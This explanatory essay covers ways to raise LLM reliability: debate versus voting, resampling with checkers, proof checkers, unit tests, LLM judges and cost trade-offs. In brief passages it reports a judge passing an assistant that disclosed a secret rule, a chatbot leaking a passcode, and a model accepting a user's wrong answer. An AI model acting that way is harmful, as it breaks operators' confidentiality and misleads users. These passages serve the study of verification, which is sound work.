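Discussion can even make the final vote slightly worse. In the example, a vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time, while a vote after one round of discussion is right 67.5% of the time. By the second vote, the same first answers have influenced all five agents, so their chance errors are less likely to cancel out.

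The proof requires each agent's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical copies that all read one another meet this condition. The proof also assumes that agents only count answers, so a rigorous argument and a lucky guess count equally. This assumption excludes the effect that debate is supposed to have. The theorem therefore shows what happens if agents ignore the quality of arguments, and only experiments can show whether they do. Choi's team found that their agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts.

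They also tried a version in which any agent that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds from about 71% to 83%, well above the vote, but it needs the answer key, so nobody could use it in practice. When the agents were instead made to favour the previous round's majority, they reached at most about 76%, no better than the original vote.

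### When a good argument counts for more

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, start from a different assumption. In their model, each agent is unsure how to interpret the question and treats the other agents' responses as evidence. Its belief in an interpretation θ after reading responses z₁ to zₙ to question x is proportional to

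P(θ) × P(x | θ) × P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ).

Suppose an agent gives the right interpretation a 30% chance, then reads an explanation that is five times as likely under the right interpretation as under the wrong one. The odds that the interpretation is right rise from 3:7 to 15:7, which raises the agent's belief to 68%. In Choi's model, the same explanation would add a single ball.

Hu and Tan's team prove that, under their assumptions, debate is more likely to end with the right answer than a vote on the first answers. They assume that at least one first response fits the right interpretation better than it fits any other, and that responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed. Their formula shows that one good response may not be enough. If the agent in the example also reads two explanations that are each three times as likely under the wrong interpretation, its belief in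 the right interpretation falls to 19%. The independence assumption is also hard to defend after the first round, because agents have then read one another's responses. The team acknowledge that the assumption can fail when agents copy each other or share strong biases.

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that the two theories are compatible. Discussion neither helps nor hurts when right and wrong answers have equal influence, and it helps when right answers have more. The disagreement is about which case describes actual models.

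Experiments by Hu, Tan and colleagues suggest that debate sometimes does better than a vote and sometimes does worse. They used seven copies of a model to judge answers on six tests, with up to ten rounds of debate. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better with debate than with a vote on all six, by 0.8 to 4.1 points. On one reasoning test, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 81.8% with a vote to 74.0% with debate, which was worse than its single answers. Most of the smaller differences were within the margin of error. On one of the tests, the seven agents were usually either all right or all wrong after two rounds, so the final vote could correct almost nothing.

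### Debating compared with revising alone

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested whether the content of other agents' arguments matters. They gave ten copies of a small model three rounds to answer difficult mathematics and science questions. In the first version, a debate, each agent read the reasoning of the other nine. In the second, each agent received the same request to revise but saw only its own previous answer. In the third, each agent read reasoning about unrelated problems. Each version ended with a vote.

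| Test and model | Debate | Revising alone | Reading unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

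Revising alone beat debate every time, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used two to three times as many tokens. Even unrelated reasoning did better than debate in five of the six comparisons, but Bertalanič and Fortuna caution that this reasoning may have helped by showing agents useful arithmetic or a clear format.

Much of the problem was that agents conformed. On the science questions, Qwen agents gave the previous round's most common answer 85.5% of the time. Following the majority is often sensible, so this alone doesn't prove a fault, but the agents also abandoned many right answers. On the mathematics problems, Ministral agents abandoned right answers 70% of the time and corrected wrong ones only 11% of the time. At least one of the ten Ministral agents had the right answer on 53% of the problems, but the vote was right on only 21%.

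On the science questions, Qwen's agents corrected 18.9% of wrong answers and abandoned 12.9% of right ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna count this as a net benefit to individual agents, but the two percentages apply to groups of different sizes. If 57 of 100 answers are right at the start of a round, about seven of them will become wrong, and about eight of the 43 wrong ones will become right. The two effects almost cancel, much as Choi's theory predicts.

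More rounds of discussion don't seem to help either. Kaesberg and colleagues varied the number of rounds before the vote from one to ten and found that accuracy tended to fall slightly with more rounds and rise slightly with more agents. They tested this on a single benchmark, and accuracy jumped at the tenth round, so the downward trend is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the fall between two and five rounds in Choi's results.

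These experiments mostly used small models that are now old, and newer ones may conform less. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had models including GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-27B discuss 50 opinion questions. Depending on the group, they strongly agreed with each other in 71–96% of replies when told to be friendly and 10–19% when told to be hostile. Yet they ended with their first choice more than 92% of the time. Since these questions had no right answers, keeping an opinion wasn't a mistake, and the same models might respond differently to a proof. But if models change only what they say about each other's arguments, discussion can't correct their answers.

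### Choosing when to debate

Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, looked for the questions on which debate helps. They compared a single answer, a vote of three, and a debate between two agents decided by a moderator, allowing each method up to 960 generated tokens per question. On questions that require combining several facts, debate scored higher than the vote for Llama 3.1 8B (43.7% to 40.3%) but lower for Ministral 3 8B (47.0% to 49.0%). Debate also used far more tokens than voting on these questions, which favoured it in the comparison. On school mathematics, Llama scored 83.3% with the vote and 60.7% with debate.

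The averages hide a clear pattern in how the three votes were split. The table covers Llama on the fact-combining questions.

| First three answers | Questions | Wrong votes debate corrected | Right votes debate spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two the same | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 16 | 2 |

Debate gave a net gain only when all three answers differed, though this pattern was weaker for Ministral. A vote has no majority in these cases, so drawing more samples might also have helped. Debating only in these cases raised accuracy above the best single method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, but neither gain was statistically significant.

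This rule misses many of the questions where debate would help. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi say that 66% of those questions had a unanimous wrong vote, but their own counts for Llama give 17 of 47, or 36%. The figure reaches 66% only when cases where two of the three answers agreed are also counted. Either way, disagreement is a better guide to where debate is unlikely to do harm than to where it is needed.

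Yoa and colleagues instead use a model's own uncertainty to decide when to hold a discussion. One agent answers first, and the system consults others only if the probabilities of the tokens in its answer are low or widely spread. On 500 mathematics problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 87.2% this way, compared with 86.4% for a vote of seven and 74.8% for an ordinary debate. The lead over the vote is only four problems, but the method used about a fifth as many tokens. Like the vote-based rule, it can't correct confident mistakes, because the system never discusses the most confident answers, and about 14% of those were wrong.

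### Giving right answers more influence

Discussion is clearly useful when participants know different things. Qian cites work by Kenton and colleagues in which debate helped a judge answer questions about an article that only the debaters could read. Without such private information, the results were mixed. Copies of one model given the same prompt have no private information, and their answers differ only because of random sampling.

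Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried to make better use of those random differences. They sampled ten answers and started the debate with five chosen to be as varied as possible. The share of questions with at least one right answer among the five rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B. But choosing varied answers discards evidence of how many samples agreed. If eight of ten agree, keeping the two that differ makes the majority look weaker. Debates that started this way beat a plain vote on most tests, but scored about two points lower than the vote on the full set of MMLU knowledge questions. Kaesberg and colleagues encouraged variety more simply, by having every agent draft an answer before reading any others, and gained up to 3.3 points.

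Zhu's team also used reinforcement learning to train agents to report their confidence from 0 to 10 and to consider the other agents' confidence. If confident answers are right more often, giving them more weight breaks the balance in Choi's model. In the urn example, if each right answer adds 1.2 balls and each wrong one adds 0.8, the expected share for the right answer rises from 60% to about 63% in one round and keeps rising. With both changes, debate beat the vote on every test for both models, by 0.2 to 7.1 points. Because the training changed the models, some of this gain may come from better models rather than from debate. A fair test would also include a plain vote among the trained models.

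A system can also use the agents' reasoning without asking them to discuss it. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) split each agent's solution into steps and merge the steps that mean the same thing, producing a tree that branches where the solutions diverge. At each split, a separate auditor model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each side, then chooses the better-supported branch, so it doesn't have to judge several complete solutions at once. The researchers also train the auditor on examples with known answers so that it doesn't simply follow the larger group.

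Across four multi-agent systems and four tests, the auditor was about 3.2 points more accurate than a majority vote. A model that judged the complete solutions did no better than the vote. When the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, the auditor found the right answer in 65% of cases on one mathematics test and 82% on another. A majority vote gets all of these cases wrong by definition, and a system that always chose a minority answer would also do well on them, so the 3.2-point gain is a fairer measure of what auditing adds.

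## Whether errors can be caught by checking

A majority vote will almost never choose a right answer that appears in only one sample out of a hundred. A checker can pick out that answer because it tests each one separately. But checkers make mistakes too, and the most damaging is the false positive, where the checker accepts a wrong answer.

Checking is often easier than answering. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 and 97 do takes only one multiplication. In other tasks the checker has to repeat most of the work. To confirm that a summary leaves out nothing important, the checker has to read the whole document. One question in the benchmark from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows a picture and asks how many coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. A checker has to count the mugs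 again, and several leading models get this count wrong. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on the benchmark, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text.

### Best-of-n and resampling

Developers use checkers to choose among samples in two main ways. In resampling, the system draws one answer at a time and returns the first that the checker accepts. If it reaches its limit on attempts without an accepted answer, it abstains. In best-of-n, the system draws n answers and returns the one the checker scores highest, even if that score is low.

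Best-of-n can get worse as n grows. Suppose 1% of a model's answers to some question contain a mistake that the checker scores above any right answer. The system returns one of these answers whenever the batch contains one, which happens about 10% of the time with 10 samples, 63% with 100 and 95% with 300. A larger batch is more likely to contain a rare right answer, but it is also more likely to contain a rare wrong answer that the checker scores too highly.

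### How accurate the accepted answers are

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and the checker accepts a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. Each attempt then produces an accepted right answer with probability ps, an accepted wrong answer with probability (1 − p)f, and otherwise a rejection. After a rejection the system tries again with the same chances. The answer it finally accepts is therefore right with probability

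ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

This formula doesn't include the number of attempts. More attempts make the system more likely to return an answer, but they don't make that answer more accurate.

If s is 95% and f is 10%, the checker accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. When the model is right half the time, about 90% of the accepted answers are right. When the model is right only a tenth of the time, only about 51% of them are right, because the model produces nine wrong answers for every right one and the checker accepts a tenth of the wrong ones.

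The same result is simpler to state as odds. Before the check, the odds that an answer is right are p to 1 − p, and acceptance multiplies these odds by s/f, which is 9.5 here. Accepting every right answer would raise this ratio only to 10, while halving the false positive rate f would double it. Aksu uses the ratio to compare checking with voting. If a model is right 55% of the time, a check with a ratio of 6 raises the accuracy of accepted answers to 88%. A majority vote would need roughly 140 independent samples to reach the same accuracy.

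### What a second check adds

A second check multiplies the odds by 9.5 again if it makes its mistakes independently of the first, but adds nothing if it accepts exactly the same wrong answers. The last column of the table shows a case in between, where every checker accepts the same 5% of wrong answers and each accepts about 5% of the others at random, so each still has a false positive rate of 10%.

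| Model's accuracy | After one check | After two independent checks | After two checks that share half their false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 90.5% | 98.9% | 94.5% |
| 10% | 51.4% | 90.9% | 65.6% |

In the last column, a third check would not help. The two checks already let through only 5.3% of wrong answers, and more checks cannot bring that below 5%. Each extra check would also reject another 5% of right answers. Shared mistakes therefore limit a series of checks much as they limited the panel of nine judges, whose votes were worth about two independent votes.

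### Coverage and selection

Much of the enthusiasm for repeated sampling came from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which drew up to 10,000 answers to each question and measured coverage, the share of questions with at least one right answer. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a small Llama 3 model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000.

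Choosing the right answer from the samples was much harder. Brown's team tried a majority vote, best-of-n with a trained verifier, and a vote weighted by the verifier's scores. All three leveled off at about 100 samples. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the method that gained most went from 40.5% to 41.4%. At least on easier problems, a better verifier would have had valid reasoning to find. When the researchers read the reasoning behind 105 right answers to school mathematics questions, more than 90% of it was valid.

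On programming tasks, unit tests could be used to select an answer from many attempts. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of the software problems in SWE-bench Lite on a single attempt and 56% within 250 attempts, while the best single-attempt system of the time fixed 43%. But the same tests were used to select the answers and to grade them, so any faulty program that passed them counted as a success. A developer using this method on new code would also have to write the tests.

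In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models resample until a program passed the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and then graded the accepted programs with a much larger set of tests. Weaker models produced more false positives, which are programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. One task asked for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained no decimals.

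A weak model therefore has two disadvantages, a lower p and a higher f for its wrong answers. Some models' accepted programs were right less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could bring those models up to GPT-4o's level. This limit depends on the checker, and better tests would raise it.

### When more attempts do harm

The formula applies only if every question is equally hard for the model. In practice, some questions are easy and others nearly impossible, and resampling affects them differently. The table compares two models that are both right half the time, with the same checker as before. One has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. The other always answers the same half of the questions correctly and always fails the rest. The remaining questions in each row get no answer.

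| Attempts allowed | Scattered errors: right | Scattered errors: wrong | Fixed errors: right | Fixed errors: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 5% | 48% | 5% |
| 2 | 70% | 7% | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | 88% | 9% | 50% | 20% |
| 20 | 90% | 10% | 50% | 44% |

If the model can't solve a question, every further attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to get past the checker. Stroebl and colleagues found that most tasks were either easy or very hard for a given model, and the easy ones passed within a few attempts. Answers accepted later came mostly from hard tasks, so they were more often wrong.

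The best number of attempts depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Stroebl's team gave one point for each right program and deducted zero to eight points for each wrong one. With a deduction of four, none of the four models they plotted benefited from more than five attempts, even if the computation was free. At high enough deductions, it was best to make no attempts. This is because, with a deduction of four, an accepted answer is worth having only if it is right more than 80% of the time, and the model that is right a tenth of the time reaches only 51%.

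The size of the effect varied between model families. For some, the false positive rate rose slowly with the number of attempts, so many more attempts were worthwhile. Stroebl's team could not explain the difference. They tested only short programming tasks, and all the models are now old. A newer model would have a higher p and probably a lower f, but the same kind of limit would apply to tasks it can't solve.

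### Checkers from strongest to weakest

A checker's strength depends mostly on the ways wrong answers can get past it. The order below is approximate, since a thorough set of unit tests may be stronger than a lookup in a poorly maintained database.

| Checker | What it tests | How a wrong answer gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Every step of a formal proof | The formal statement differs from the intended one |
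| Lookup rule | Agreement with a trusted record | The record is wrong or out of date |
| Unit tests | Behaviour on chosen inputs | The fault affects only other inputs |
| Model judge | Whether the answer appears to meet a requirement | The judge misses evidence or shares the mistake |
| Format test | The form of the answer | The answer is wrong but has the right form |

### Proof checkers

To use a proof checker such as Lean, someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic and the chosen axioms. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as having no false positives. If the false positive rate f is zero, accepted answers are always right, however weak the model. A model that found a valid proof once in a million attempts would still be reliable, as long as someone could pay for the attempts. If the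 checker accepted 0.1% of wrong proofs, about 99.9% of the proofs it accepted from that model would be wrong.

This makes proof checkers well suited to very large searches. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Kakaes writes in *Transformation*, a newsletter on mathematics and AI, that the result resolved one of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems. Kelly and colleagues describe the work as formally verified, so mathematicians can rely on the proof without trusting the agents that wrote it.

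In a later release, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI also corrected 14 manuscripts within 24 hours.

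The three withdrawn manuscripts presumably had no complete Lean proof of their claimed results, or had a proof of a different or weaker statement. With a complete proof, the results would have held despite the faulty argument, and the withdrawals would have been unnecessary. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it counts only errors found on the first day, and errors are harder to find in a paper without a formal proof.

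Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For natural numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, because the natural numbers contain no negatives. An author who forgets this may prove a statement that is easier than the one in the paper. Someone still has to read the definitions and the statement, but these are usually far shorter than the proof.

A proof checker can also reject a valid proof, for example by running out of time. Stroebl and colleagues consider this less serious than a false positive, because the system can try again. The greater limitation is that few tasks outside mathematics and some kinds of software have a precise statement to prove.

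### Unit tests

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Passing shows that the program works on the tested inputs, which may be a tiny fraction of those it will receive. Stroebl's team closely read ten false positives, which are programs that passed the original tests but failed a larger set, and found logic errors, failures on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and programs too slow for large inputs. False positives were also harder to read and followed naming conventions less often, by every measure the team used.

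Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues ran the tests from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. In 35 of 122 problems, at least one of these solutions failed. Some problems allowed several correct outputs but the tests accepted only one, and some test inputs broke the problem's rules. On such problems, resampling partly selects for programs that happen to match the quirks of the tests.

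Other tests gave different results when run again on the same program, a flaw Brown's team found in 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems. Two of these problems involved Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a program that didn't sort its output could pass on one run and fail on the next. Unreliable tests are especially harmful to resampling, because each new attempt gives a faulty program another chance to pass by luck.

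### Format and lookup rules

A format test takes almost no compute and catches some serious faults, such as a missing field or a date in the 13th month. It is weak by itself because most wrong answers can have the right format. It is more useful when bad formatting and bad reasoning occur together, as they did in MAKER.

A lookup rule compares an answer with a trusted source, for example by checking that an invoice number exists in the accounts. Often the system can take the value directly from the source instead of having the model generate it. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* (November 2026) compared six ways to improve the reliability of a system that extracts records. Fixed rules did better than paid models, and the article recommends replacing generation with lookups where possible. The improvement can be large, but lookups work only for facts that someone has already recorded.

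### Models as judges

Developers often can't check essays, research reports and most office work by running something or looking up an answer, so they ask another model to judge the result. Many give the judge a rubric, a list of specific requirements, and ask whether the answer meets each one. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 such decisions that people had labelled. The models judged research reports averaging about 7,000 tokens and records of coding agents at work averaging about 49,000.

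They scored each judge by its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met requirements the judge marked as met (s above) and the share of unmet ones it marked as unmet (1 − f). Random guessing scores 50.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 |
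| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judges did about as well as people. If GPT-5.4's errors on coding agents were evenly split between the two kinds, s would be 89.4% and f 10.6%, close to the values in the worked example. A single judge this good can raise a model's accuracy from 50% to about 90%, but if the model is usually wrong, one judge isn't enough to make it reliable. Errors also add up over a rubric. If a judge were right on 95% of requirements and its errors were independent, it would judge all 20 requirements of a report correctly only 36% of the time.

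Judges had the most trouble when the evidence was scattered through a long record, such as when checking whether an agent had used its tools properly throughout. In one example, an assistant was told never to reveal secret keys and never to mention this rule. It refused to paste a key but explained the rule to the user, and the judge passed it. Taking a majority vote of several judgements improved accuracy, with diminishing returns. Judging several requirements at once saved computation but lowered accuracy.

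These figures may be somewhat better than a company would get in practice, because Peng's team removed about 6% of the requirements as ambiguous or impossible to verify, and a company's own rubrics will contain some requirements like these. But better judges are now available than the ones in the study.

Aksu recommends using a different model as the judge, so that it is less likely to repeat the first model's mistakes, and asking it to find a specific flaw instead of rating the answer. The advice is sensible, though Kohli's results suggest that using a judge from a different company removes only a small part of the shared error. Aksu also recommends treating a checker's crash or timeout as a rejection, so that technical faults never cause the system to accept an answer.

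### Combining many weak verifiers

If no single verifier is good enough, a developer can combine many. *Weaver* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen, 2025) used more than 30 open-weight verifiers to choose among 100 answers to each question. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, individual verifiers chose a right answer between 43% and 62% of the time. The worst was no better than taking the model's first answer, which was right 42.9% of the time.

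Weaver first turns each verifier's scores into yes-or-no verdicts, using a labelled 1% of the data to set the thresholds. It discards verifiers that give nearly every answer the same verdict. It then estimates each remaining verifier's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others, gives more weight to the accurate ones, and calculates the probability that each answer is right.

With answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a majority vote scored 45.5% on these questions and Weaver scored 72.1%. At least one of the 100 answers was right for 82.8% of the questions, so Weaver achieved about 70% of the possible gain over the vote. Weaver averaged 87.7% across its tests, one point above o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained specifically for such problems. A model with only 400 million weights, trained to imitate the combined verifiers, retained up to 98.7% of their accuracy while using 99.97%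 less computation.

The questions are multiple choice, so lucky guesses raise this ceiling, as they did in the test on Colombian law. The much weaker Llama 3.1 8B had a higher ceiling, 95.2%, although a majority vote of its answers was right only 30.7% of the time.

Weaver's method of estimating accuracy assumes that, for a given right answer, verifiers err independently. Kohli tried a method that also relied on agreement, and it slightly lowered the accuracy of the nine judges because they shared mistakes. Weaver's gains show that its method can help even when the assumption is false, perhaps because Weaver starts with more varied verifiers and discards the worst. A developer needs some labelled questions to find out whether such a method will help.

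### Requiring k approvals out of n

A system can also run one checker several times and accept an answer only if at least k of n checks approve it. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, worked out how to choose k and n. If each check approves a right answer with probability s, and the checks are independent, the answer passes with probability

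S = Σ C(n, i) sⁱ (1 − s)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checks out of n. Replacing s with f gives F, the probability that a wrong answer passes. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then

(1 − p)F / (pS + (1 − p)F).

If one check costs c times as much as generating an answer, the average cost of an accepted answer, measured in single generations, is

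(1 + nc) / (pS + (1 − p)F).

If a single check accepts 95% of right answers (s) and 10% of wrong ones (f), requiring two approvals out of three is better on both measures, accepting 99.3% of right answers and 2.8% of wrong ones. Requiring all three approvals accepts only 0.1% of wrong answers but rejects 14% of right ones, so the system has to generate more answers.

Watts and Sokol tested the design on two narrow tasks with old models. In one, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and GPT-4o-mini accepted it 62% of the time. In the other, a customer service bot built on GPT-3.5 revealed a secret passcode on 22% of attempts. Watts and Sokol made two predictions for each task. The simple one used the formulas above, which treat all bad answers as equally likely to pass a check. The other used a separate approval rate for each answer in a sample.

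| | Mathematics problem | Passcode |
|---|---|---|
| Failures without checks | 62% | 22% |
| Predicted, if all bad answers are equally convincing | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Predicted, if some are more convincing | 17.2% | 4.2% |
| Measured over 1,000 accepted answers | 15.6% | 3.2% |

The paper gives the rule as four approvals out of six, but the simple predictions match the formulas only with a threshold of three. With four, the formulas give 3.7% and 0.4%. The measured results also fit three, so the paper probably misreports the threshold.

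Both predictions were reasonably close at this low level of checking, but they diverge quickly as the target gets stricter. If all bad answers are equally convincing, each tenfold cut in failures requires 3.8 more generations per answer on the mathematics problem and 3.5 more on the passcode task. If some are more convincing than others, it requires 9.9 and 13.4 more, because the convincing ones make up a growing share of the remaining failures and take many more checks to remove.

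Watts and Sokol calculate that a failure rate of one in a trillion would take about 109 and 160 generations per answer. They extrapolate far beyond their samples of 100 and 50 answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 to the mathematics problem were wrong but would pass every check. At least 0.26% of accepted answers would then be wrong however many checks the system ran, and a sample of 100 would most likely contain no such answer. Watts and Sokol state the condition that rules this out: at least one good answer must have a higher approval rate than every bad one. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this.

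### Correcting errors or withholding answers

If a system extracts 100 records and 80 are right, a check with the usual error rates will return 76 of the right ones and 2 of the wrong ones, and withhold the other 22. Accuracy rises from 80% to 97%, but the company has four fewer correct records. InfoQ saw this when it tested voting and self-correction, which withheld doubtful records instead of correcting them. It therefore recommends tracking yield, the amount of good output from the whole batch, ahead of raw accuracy.

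Resampling can produce right answers for withheld cases only if the model sometimes gets those cases right. InfoQ found that the first step, extracting the data, limited the yield of the whole system, and recommends fixing that step before adding checks. If the extraction step has lost a field from a document, a later check may detect that it's missing but can't recover it without going back to the document.

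Withholding an answer is still useful when someone else can handle the case. Suppose a right answer gains a company one point, a wrong one loses it four, and passing the case to an employee gains it half a point after paying for the employee's time. If an answer is right with probability q, returning it gains q − 4(1 − q) points on average. This exceeds half a point only when q is above 90%. If no employee is available and a withheld case is worth nothing, the threshold falls to 80%.

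The confidence that agents reported in Rabanser's study was often a poor way to estimate q for such a rule. Agreement between different verifiers can work better. When at least 20 of Weaver's verifiers agreed on a GPQA question, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 48% when they were evenly split. Under the 90% rule, the company would return the answers that at least 20 verifiers agreed on and pass the evenly split cases to an employee.

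## What the added reliability costs compared with a stronger model

A wrapper's extra model calls use more tokens and may make users wait longer. Engineers also have to build and maintain the wrapper, and people have to handle the cases it leaves unanswered. Running the samples in parallel removes most of the extra waiting but doesn't reduce the tokens or the work. A stronger model also costs more per answer, so the choice depends on how many errors each option removes for the money.

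### Three cheap answers or one expensive one

Suppose a cheap model costs 1 unit per answer and is right 90% of the time, while a strong one costs 10 units and is right 97% of the time. If the cheap model's errors are independent, a majority vote of three of its answers is right 97.2% of the time, slightly more often than the strong model, and costs 3 units instead of 10.

Now suppose the cheap model gives the same wrong answer to 6% of questions every time it is asked, and its other errors are scattered over the rest. Its accuracy is still 90%, but three votes raise it only to 93.5%, and no number of votes can raise it above 94%.

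| System | Cost per question | Accuracy if errors are independent | Accuracy if 6% are always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model, one answer | 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Cheap model, three votes | 3 | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| Cheap model, five votes | 5 | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| Cheap model, nine votes | 9 | 99.9% | 94.0% |
| Strong model, one answer | 10 | 97.0% | 97.0% |

The last column shows that returns to extra samples diminish quickly. Going from one answer to three costs 57 units for each error removed, and going from three to five costs 467. Switching from three votes to the strong model costs 200 units per error removed, so five votes are never the best choice. A company should take a single cheap answer if an error costs it less than 57 units, three votes if it costs between 57 and 200, and the strong model if it costs more than 200.

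Real price gaps can be smaller than the tenfold gap in the example. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, five times its prices for GPT-6 Sol. If the strong model in the example cost 5 units instead of 10, it would remove errors for 57 units each, the same as three votes, and would remove twice as many. Voting would then almost never be the best choice.

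The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* reports that Astra cost less per task than earlier models despite its higher token price, and that it often needed far fewer output tokens.

### Saving money and time on votes

A system can save money by drawing two answers and asking for a third only if they disagree. On yes-or-no questions, this gives the same result as always drawing three. If errors were independent, the cheap model's first two answers would disagree 18% of the time, so the average cost would fall from 3 units to 2.2. But questions that need a third answer would take longer, because the third call can't start until the first two finish.

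Parallel calls avoid that delay, although the system may have to wait for the slowest one. Suppose a call takes 10 seconds 90% of the time and 30 seconds otherwise, for an average of 12 seconds. Waiting for all three parallel calls takes 15.4 seconds on average. If the system stops as soon as two answers agree, it can often finish faster than a single call, because one slow call doesn't hold it up. *The Six Sigma Agent* reports that running 5 to 13 calls per step increased waiting time by 47% and that using small models cut costs by 80%. Five calls can't cost less than one call to the same model, so the saving must be relative to a more expensive model.

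Votes on the same question share a prompt, so later votes can reuse it at a lower price. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, storing a prompt costs $12.50 per million tokens and reusing it costs $1. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token output, one ordinary call costs 15 cents. If the second and third votes start after the system has stored the prompt, three votes cost about 30 cents instead of 45.

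Sending questions to employees can cost much more than the tokens. Suppose the system draws two cheap answers and sends the question to an employee when they disagree. In the example with fixed errors, the answers disagree on 7.7% of questions. If the employee's time costs 100 units per question, the average cost is 9.7 units per question, almost as much as the strong model. Even if the employee is always right, accuracy reaches only 93.8%, because the two answers agree on all the fixed errors and those questions never reach the employee.

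Engineering is mostly a fixed cost, so it matters less as the number of questions grows. If a unit is one cent, taking three votes costs 7 cents less per question than using the strong model. A voting wrapper that costs $10,000 to build would then pay for itself after about 143,000 questions, not counting maintenance, if the company can accept the wrapper's accuracy.

### When a small model wins

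MAKER, the system that solved the million-move puzzle, is the clearest case of a small model with votes costing less than stronger models. Meyerson and colleagues estimate the cost of a task with s steps as roughly

c × s × k / (v(2p − 1)),

where c is the price of one response, k is the lead a vote needs, p is the accuracy per step, and v is the share of responses that pass the length and format tests. A cheap model is a bargain only if its accuracy is high enough. At 99.9% accuracy, a model priced at 1 unit needs about three votes per step, so it costs 3 units. A model at a tenth of that price but with 60% accuracy needs about 210 votes and costs 21. A perfect model that charges 5 units and answers once costs 5.

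Meyerson's team chose gpt-4.1-mini over both gpt-4.1-nano, which had a lower token price, and the reasoning model o3-mini, which made fewer errors. They calculate that this choice saved thousands of dollars on the full run. Reasoning models with higher token prices than those they compared would have cost more even if they had answered each move only once and never made a mistake. This advantage depended on the task, because gpt-4.1-mini made so few mistakes that a stronger model had little to improve.

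### Spending the same computation in different ways

The best-known comparison of extra computation with a larger model is *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell et al., 2024), which tested a PaLM 2 model from Google on competition mathematics. It used more revision on easy questions and more search among alternatives on hard ones. This was up to about four times as efficient as ordinary best-of-n. At equal total computation, the smaller model could beat one about 14 times larger on questions it already sometimes answered correctly, but the larger model was better on the hardest questions.

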